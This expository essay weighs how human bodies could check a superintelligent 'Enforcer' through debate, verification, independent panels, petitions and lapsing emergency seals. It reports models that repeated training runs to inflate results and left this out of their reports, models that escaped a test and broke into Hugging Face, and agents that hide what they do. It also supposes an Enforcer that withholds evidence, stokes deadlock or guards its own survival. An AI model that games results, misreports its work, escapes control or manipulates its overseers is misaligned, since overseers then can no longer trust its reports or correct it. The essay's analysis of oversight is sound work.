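Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge, using programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One model proposed a solution, a second acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five combinations of models tested, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

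The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two combinations where it didn't help, the judge checked far less when it had a critic and took the objections on trust. The doctors who abandoned right answers because a citation looked supportive may have made a similar mistake. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

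Debate can help across a wide gap in ability. In one of the successful combinations, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5 per cent. But the judge could see the whole puzzle and the proposed answer, and a mistake in a puzzle is often easy to confirm once someone points it out.

The gap in ability between a listing body and the Enforcer would be much wider than in any of these experiments. Elasky and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured how success in four kinds of oversight contest changed with the size of the gap. Debate did best for any given gap, but success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

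*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to protect people against persuasion with a second AI. This warden follows the conversation and privately warns the person when it sees a problem. It cannot read the first AI's hidden reasoning, so it has to recognise manipulation from the words alone. A warden much weaker than the Enforcer might miss the same tricks that people miss.

These experiments also have a limit that a larger budget would not remove. Researchers must know the right answer to count a judge's mistakes, so they can study people who know less than the adviser only on questions that somebody has already settled. That excludes the situation that matters most for the Enforcer, in which only the machine has the answer.

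Persuasion about values is even harder to measure, because there are no wrong answers for researchers to count. An adviser might change the members' votes by convincing them that clean water matters less than they had thought, or that no risk to civilisation is ever worth taking.

### Claims that are easier to check than to discover

Most people in these experiments worked alone, with little time and no staff to run tests. A listing body would have laboratories, months for many decisions and rival governments looking for mistakes. An example from cryptography involves experts with this kind of support and a discovery they had failed to make.

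HAWK was a new digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent an electronic message. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

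Other experts could check the attack without trusting the machine, because it came with code that they could run against the smallest version of HAWK. The designers had thought that breaking this version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack needed only about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) also gives a mathematical proof that the method works for larger versions, though these remain impractical to break. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026). Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had more than a day to check it.

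The case is encouraging for human listing, but the experts were only slightly behind the machine. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The designers also knew what to do next, because larger keys would have made HAWK secure again but too inefficient to compete with other schemes. Officials without this expertise could have run the code and seen that HAWK had a weakness, but they would have had to ask someone else whether to repair it or abandon it.

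Tests can also expose a false alarm. In June 2026, four researchers published a different attack on HAWK and argued that it would work quickly even for large keys if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen spent about two days programming the attack with the help of AI models. By the researchers' formula, doubling the size of the problem would multiply the number of attempts by about eight. In his tests, a closely related quantity grew about 360-fold. Within ten days of the paper, he published an analysis showing that one of the assumptions was wrong.

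The same Anthropic model made another discovery that was much harder to check, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The attack would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, far too many for anyone to run, so people have to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

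*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, argues that verification is now the bottleneck in this kind of research because models produce many results that look real but aren't. Software can check a formal proof, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the proven statement means what people think it means. A listing body could have the same problem with a proof that some machine can never copy itself outdoors. The proof might be valid but define "outdoors" in a way that leaves out warm, polluted rivers.

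Claims that a danger exists are often easier to check than claims that it doesn't. One working attack is enough to prove that a cipher is weak, but a cipher that has survived every attack so far may still be weak. In the AES work, the model's first answers firmly ruled out improving on the existing attacks, and it made no attempt to do so. After the researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, it found one within days. Anyone relying on its first answers to decide whether a better attack existed would have wrongly concluded that none did.

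### Measuring what a machine has achieved

People can also catch an adviser that exaggerates if they can measure the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

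Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent once Epoch allowed for the extra time. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their recorded reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue and deceived mostly by omission.

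Epoch caught the exaggeration because it had the training runs, the recorded reasoning and a known result for comparison. In a related experiment described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original researchers to grade the attempts. The researchers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they knew more about them than most reviewers would.

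A listing body could use the same methods to check some of the Enforcer's claims. It could ask for every experiment behind a proposal, including the failures, and have its own scientists repeat a few. But if it saw only a carefully written report, it might approve a proposal that was misleading even though every sentence in it was true.

### Forecasts about technologies nobody has built

The most important claims in a proposal would be forecasts of what a technology would do after its release, and these are the hardest to check. For example, the Enforcer might make such forecasts in proposing a ban on the self-copying water filters.

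| Claim about the filters | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The particles can copy themselves in seawater | A test in a sealed tank |
| Their number doubles every day | Counting them in the tank |
| A student could make them from two published papers | Asking a few chemists to try |
| Bacteria would not eat them or crowd them out | Releasing them, or waiting for an accident |
| Nobody will find a defence in time | Waiting |

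People could check the first three claims in a few months, though the tests would carry some risk. No test could settle the last two both safely and quickly. Small experiments with soil or seawater would help, but they could not include every organism the particles might reach in the wild.

Checking the easy claims would not make up for this. Suppose the members confirm that the particles survive in seawater and double every day. They still have to estimate the chance that nothing in nature stops the particles, and reasonable scientists might put it anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. The estimate of the overall danger would then vary a thousandfold, however carefully the members had checked everything else. If the Enforcer gave a figure of 1 in 20, the members would have little basis for disputing it.

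One topic in the experiment by Carro and colleagues was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. The judges had to decide such matters as whether safety concerns about it exist, which anyone can look up. A listing body would have to decide, without an answer to look up, whether mirror bacteria would actually spread and kill people.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users accept an AI system's advice more readily when it is harder to verify independently. A dishonest Enforcer could therefore mislead the members most easily on claims that are hard to verify, because they are likely to question those claims least.

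The members might instead judge the Enforcer by its record. They could ask it to predict the results of thousands of experiments that nobody had yet done, and then do some of them. If they tested 300 predictions and all came true, the members could be 95 per cent confident that the Enforcer was wrong less than about 1 per cent of the time on predictions of that kind.

The record would be good evidence of the Enforcer's ability, but weaker evidence of its honesty about claims that nobody could test. A dishonest Enforcer would have good reason to be accurate about claims that people would check. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the wrong ones began.

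The record would also have a gap wherever the ban worked, because nobody would see what the banned technology would have done. *Man and machine* describes a similar problem with bail, where researchers can see whether released defendants commit crimes but not whether jailed defendants would have. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this because the courts assigned cases to judges at random. Lenient judges released some of the people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could see how those people behaved. To test the Enforcer's forecasts in the same way, the listing body would have to let somebody build a few of the technologies that the Enforcer expected to end civilisation.

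## Arrangements meant to keep the human decision real

Even if people can't check many of the Enforcer's claims, they can try to stop it from controlling what they hear. The Enforcer could exert that control by choosing which technologies come to a vote, withholding evidence or framing the choice, and this would become easier as human experts retired. Governments have tried smaller versions of most of the obvious remedies.

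### Panels that warn but do not enforce

A listing body that hears only from the Enforcer can't tell what the Enforcer has left out. A second source of warnings would make it harder for the Enforcer to hide evidence or keep a danger off the agenda. Two new panels of scientists, neither with any power to enforce, provide such warnings about AI.

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A separate panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The law presumes a model is that powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's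 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the members, at present 31, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation, take some other measure or close the alert. If the office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups, but the binding article provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

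The panel can also ask for a company's documents if a third of its members agree, but the AI Office can refuse. If the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues may see the documents. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore have to rely on their colleagues' account of the documents.

The panel also depends on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to warn. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members receive pay only for tasks the Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on her own initiative is not paid for that work.

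According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained full investigative powers. But it appointed the members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

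Almost immediately afterwards, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel held a European Commission special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, and later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no qualified alert, so the panel's main power remains untested. An alert would have added little, since the Office already knew about the incident. The panel's questions may have been more useful, because a company that has to answer outsiders' questions has less freedom to choose how it describes what happened.

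The 40-member United Nations panel has fewer powers, but it depends less on an enforcer. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 to inform governments without telling them what to do. It summarises existing research, so it relies largely on what companies and other scientists publish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the UN's climate panel, whose reports take six or seven years and whose summaries need governments' approval. The AI panel's findings don't need that approval. On 21 September, it released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened about two months earlier.

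According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. This finding would matter to anyone planning an Enforcer. However, because the panel produces its short briefs quickly, they receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

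The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A warning may therefore reach governments that can't judge whether it is right.

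The report leaves out military uses of AI because the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters. An adviser with the same limit could not have told a listing body about the Soviet programme that produced the Novichok agents, even if the adviser had known about it.

The panels are not entirely independent of AI companies or of each other. In June 2026, four of the UN panel's members had their main jobs at large American technology firms. The EU bars its panel's members from holding jobs or contracts with AI companies if these could affect their independence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's. This overlap is not improper, but the same warning from both panels would be worth slightly less than two separate opinions.

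### AI systems that advise against the Enforcer

Human panels may be too slow or too poorly informed to contradict a superintelligent machine, so the listing body might want AI advisers of its own. But ordinary AI agents, like the Enforcer, could have hidden aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to avoid this problem by explaining the world without trying to change it.

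A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that could account for the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The AI would weigh many theories by how well they explained the data, rather than pick the most convincing one and argue for it, so its answers should be uncertain wherever good theories conflicted.

This could expose false confidence. If the Enforcer put the chance of disaster from the water filters at 1 in 20, a Scientist AI might report that the evidence was compatible with anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. The members still wouldn't know the true figure, but they would know that the Enforcer had claimed more than the evidence could support. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. Blocking the Enforcer's actions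 would require a way to physically stop it.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. Even if the idea works, someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. The quality of its answers would also be limited by its data. If the Enforcer ran the world's surveillance system and supplied most of the observations, it could mislead even an honest Scientist AI by choosing which ones to pass on.

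Several AI systems could also compete to find faults in the Enforcer's proposals. In the debate experiments, a critic sometimes helped weaker judges, but how much several critics would help depends on whether they miss different faults.

Suppose each of three advisers has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw in a misleading proposal. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. But suppose half of each adviser's failures have a common cause, such as a false claim in data that all three learned from. All three will then miss the flaw at least 10 per cent of the time, and adding more advisers with the same weakness won't bring the figure below that.

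Existing models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company were especially alike, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Using AI advisers from rival developers would therefore protect against shared mistakes less than one might hope.

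If the training methods of the company that built the Enforcer gave it a hidden preference for its own survival, they may also have given that company's advisers a preference for protecting the Enforcer, which would be a worse problem than shared mistakes. The listing body could look for overlap between advisers by mixing deliberately false proposals with real ones and recording which advisers missed the same ones. This would measure ordinary errors fairly well but would be less likely to reveal a shared aim, since the advisers might recognise the tests.

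A more basic difficulty is that if the list includes building another superintelligence, as the Gatekeeper's does, an adviser as capable as the Enforcer would be illegal. The listing body could write an exemption, but it would probably ask the Enforcer how wide the exemption could safely be.

### Letting anyone propose

Independent advisers can still overlook a danger, or decide not to mention it. The listing body could therefore accept proposals from anyone. Under American drug law, for example, any interested party may petition the government to control a drug, change the controls or remove them.

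A right to propose changes is of little use without a deadline for the answer. In 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws petitioned for looser controls on cannabis, and the government at first refused to consider the petition. In 1988 an administrative judge at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) recommended loosening the controls, but the agency's head rejected his recommendation, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1994, 22 years after the petition. The US law on toxic chemicals is better because it gives the environmental regulator 90 days to answer a petition and lets a petitioner go to court if the regulator refuses.

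Letting anyone submit proposals also brings in many bad ones. If a million people wrote to the listing body, somebody would have to sort the letters, and the Enforcer would be the obvious candidate. Scientists have rehearsed an alternative for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a forum, open to experts from all member states, that would first gather information on a topic, and a smaller group that would then study it.

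Thirty-eight people from 32 countries took part in the small-group rehearsal in Trieste in February 2024. Both stages were by invitation only, and the participants did not try to agree on recommendations, so the exercise provided little evidence about how to run an open forum or what happens when experts disagree about the advice. A listing body that used this method could also have people study a random sample of the proposals it had screened out, so that screeners could never be sure a proposal they rejected would go unexamined.

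The right to propose would probably work better for removals than for new listings. The owner of a closed painkiller factory knows what she has lost and has a strong reason to petition, but nobody can petition to list a danger that only the Enforcer has noticed.

### Reasons and evidence that others can check

The listing body could refuse to vote on a proposal until the proposer publishes its reasons and whatever others need to repeat its results. American courts expect something similar of agencies. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), an appeals court held that an agency should not base rules on crucial data that only it has seen. Requiring disclosure makes evidence harder to withhold, though an agency can still leave out a study that nobody else knows exists.

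A strict version of the rule can exclude good evidence. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to give less weight to some studies whose underlying data other people could not examine. Many researchers objected, because important studies of air pollution use confidential medical records. A federal court struck down the EPA's rule within a month. The problem would be harder for a listing body when evidence is too dangerous to publish. If the body showed that evidence only to a few trusted experts, everyone else would have to rely on them, much as most of the EU panel relies on three colleagues.

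Forecasts also can't satisfy a rule that results must be reproducible. The listing body could at least require the Enforcer to separate what tests have confirmed from what it predicts, and to state in advance which observations would prove its predictions wrong.

A standard form would make it harder for the Enforcer to influence the decision through framing. For the water filters, the form might require expected deaths with and without a ban over the same period, the range of uncertainty, and the effects of at least one milder restriction. The Enforcer could then no longer choose a time period to make the danger look larger or smaller. But it would still supply the numbers, and if the members asked it to design the form, it would regain much of its influence over the framing.

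### Emergency listings that lapse

Some proposals are too urgent for these arrangements. In the early 1980s, an ordinary US drug listing took six to twelve months, during which chemists could sell slightly altered molecules that no schedule covered. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily put a substance on the strictest schedule if necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary listing lasted one year and could be extended by six months. Congress later lengthened the listing to two years and the extension to one year.

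The temporary procedure is fast because it leaves out much of the usual checking. For an ordinary listing, the government must consider eight factors and get a scientific evaluation from the health department, which is independent of the official seeking the ban and can veto the listing. A temporary listing requires 30 days' notice and consideration of only three factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health. The health department can still comment, but its comments don't bind the Attorney General, so it has no veto in an emergency, when the official seeking the ban is under the most pressure to act.

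Daniel and Lyrissa Touby challenged the procedure after they were convicted of making a stimulant called Euphoria, which the DEA had temporarily listed. They argued that Congress had given away its power to make law, and that the Attorney General should not be able to both list a drug and prosecute people for making it. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It found that the law gave the Attorney General enough guidance, and that the Constitution divides power between the branches of government but does not restrict how power is divided within a branch.

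The Court added that a defendant could challenge a temporary listing at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a separate opinion, thought the law would otherwise be unconstitutional. *Touby* therefore allows one official to both list and enforce for a while, but a court can overrule him. A laboratory closed by the Enforcer would need a similar hearing within days, because the closure would come before any trial.

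Temporary listing removes most of the advantage of proposing late. An Enforcer that waited until the last hours to report a danger would get only a short ban, during which people could investigate. The notice period can also give the public time to object. In August 2016 the DEA announced a temporary ban on the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain, and withdrew it that October after a public outcry.

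Temporary bans can become permanent without much further study. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily listed a family of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Many of the chemicals were probably dangerous, and few politicians would have wanted responsibility for letting the ban lapse. Members of a listing body would feel the same pressure over a technology that the Enforcer had called a threat to civilisation. They could resist it by requiring new evidence for every renewal, gathered by someone other than the Enforcer.

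### A court that decides what the list means

An Enforcer that interprets the list can extend it without a vote. Having a court interpret the list instead would prevent this, and the court would also hear both sides. The owner of the water laboratory knows her particles better than any diplomat does, and can point out what the Enforcer has left out or exaggerated.

It was unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's models broke in after escaping from a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Maarten Herbosch, a member of the EU panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The AI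 Office has to decide how to interpret the Act first, and the EU's courts may correct its interpretation much later.

Courts that have the final say over what a law means can also leave that decision to the agency that enforces it. From 1984 to 2024, under the Chevron doctrine, American judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, partly because agencies knew more about their subjects. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges asked to decide whether a particle "copies itself" would have a much stronger reason to defer to the Enforcer.

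A court also hears only the cases that somebody brings, so it would rarely learn about a listed project that the Enforcer chose to ignore.

### Paying people to stay informed

All these arrangements need people who can recognise a bad argument about synthetic biology or self-copying machines. Such people could become scarce quickly if experts come to rely on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After AI came into regular use, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients examined without it. The two periods were only months apart, though the study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall.

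Governments could slow the decline with a fund for laboratories, students and long careers that neither the Enforcer's builders nor a single annual budget vote could cut. The experts would need to decide some cases without the Enforcer's help to stay in practice. A few would also need permission to study banned technologies in sealed laboratories, for the reason the American consultants gave in 1946, although any such laboratory could cause an accident.

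Ordinary funding is easy to lose. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to avoid relying on the executive branch's experts. A new majority that wanted to cut spending closed it in 1995. An office that mostly confirms what the Enforcer has already reported would seem even more dispensable, because its value lies in the rare cases when the Enforcer is wrong.

Few people may end up doing this work. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In a November open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the means to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

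Not every country would need a full set of experts. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes the UN panel's November brief on AI skills, which finds that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and that they can test systems with their own native speakers. A small state could specialise in one field and check the Enforcer's work in that field for everyone. But money can't guarantee that good scientists will want the job. The consultants of 1946 had the same worry about inspectors, and checking a machine that is nearly always right may be even duller than inspecting a factory.

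### When the listing body is deadlocked

Most of these safeguards take time, and some give objectors new ways to delay. The table compares how long several existing procedures take.

| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| AI Office decides what to do about a complete alert | Up to 2 weeks |
| Notice before a temporary US drug listing | At least 30 days |
| UN panel publishes its brief on the Hugging Face break-in | About 2 months after the event |
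| Novichok agents join the chemical weapons schedules | 600 days |

Even two weeks may be too long for the fastest-moving dangers. The second water laboratory's particles, for example, copy themselves only when fed a synthetic ingredient. The list bans machines that can copy themselves in the open environment, but not research that might lead to them. One Monday, the Enforcer learns that the staff plan to remove the need for the ingredient by Friday, and it proposes a ban on this research. The listing body has fifteen members and needs ten votes to add an entry. Six members represent countries that want cheaper filters, and they vote no, so the proposal fails.

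If the Enforcer has to wait for a successful vote, it can only watch until the staff have made a particle that the list already covers. By then somebody may have rinsed one into a drain, causing a catastrophe that the Enforcer had seen coming for four days. But if the new particles fail outside the laboratory, as the six members' scientists expected, the deadlock will have kept a false alarm from stopping useful research.

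Now suppose the Enforcer may act provisionally. On Monday night it seals the laboratory for 30 days without destroying anything. The members have time to send their own scientists, and one of the six may change her mind. If none does, the outcome depends on what the rules provide for a deadlock:

- If the seal lapses without ten votes to keep it, the laboratory reopens and the danger returns.
- If the seal stays until ten members vote to lift it, any six members can keep it in place indefinitely.

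The Enforcer would need ten supporters under the first rule and only six under the second. The second rule would also give it a reason to encourage deadlock, perhaps by sending each side the evidence most likely to harden its position. A lapse is therefore a safer check on the Enforcer, but it leaves the world exposed when the Enforcer is right.

Even if each seal lapses after a month, the Enforcer holds part of the listing power, because it alone decides what is banned during that month. If it could reseal the same laboratory on slightly different grounds, twelve seals in a row would amount to a ban of nearly a year without a successful vote.

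A rule might allow a seal only when waiting would do more expected harm than sealing. With the earlier figures of 300,000 lives saved a year and a billion people killed in an accident, a month's delay would mean 25,000 more deaths, so the seal is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than 1 in 40,000. But the Enforcer would supply the estimate, and hardly anyone could prove that a new technology's risk was lower than 1 in 40,000. The rule would therefore do little to restrain the Enforcer unless it was honest.

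Limits that don't depend on the Enforcer's estimates would work better. The listing body could require a vote before a second seal on the same project, let a simple majority of eight extend a seal once, and cap the number in force at any time. A cap of twenty would keep the Enforcer from shutting down a whole industry, but it would also keep it from sealing a twenty-first project that was a real danger. The members could also put a few experts on call to approve each seal within an hour. The experts would have little time to question the evidence, but over many cases they might notice that the Enforcer kept sealing laboratories that worked on ways to switch it off.

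For technologies that could cause a catastrophe in a single accident, provisional sealing with a lapse seems better than waiting, if the Enforcer obeys the rules. On the thirty-first day, the members would also see whether it reopened a laboratory that it still considered dangerous. An Enforcer that meant to keep its power could pass this test for years, as long as none of the laboratories it had to reopen threatened it.
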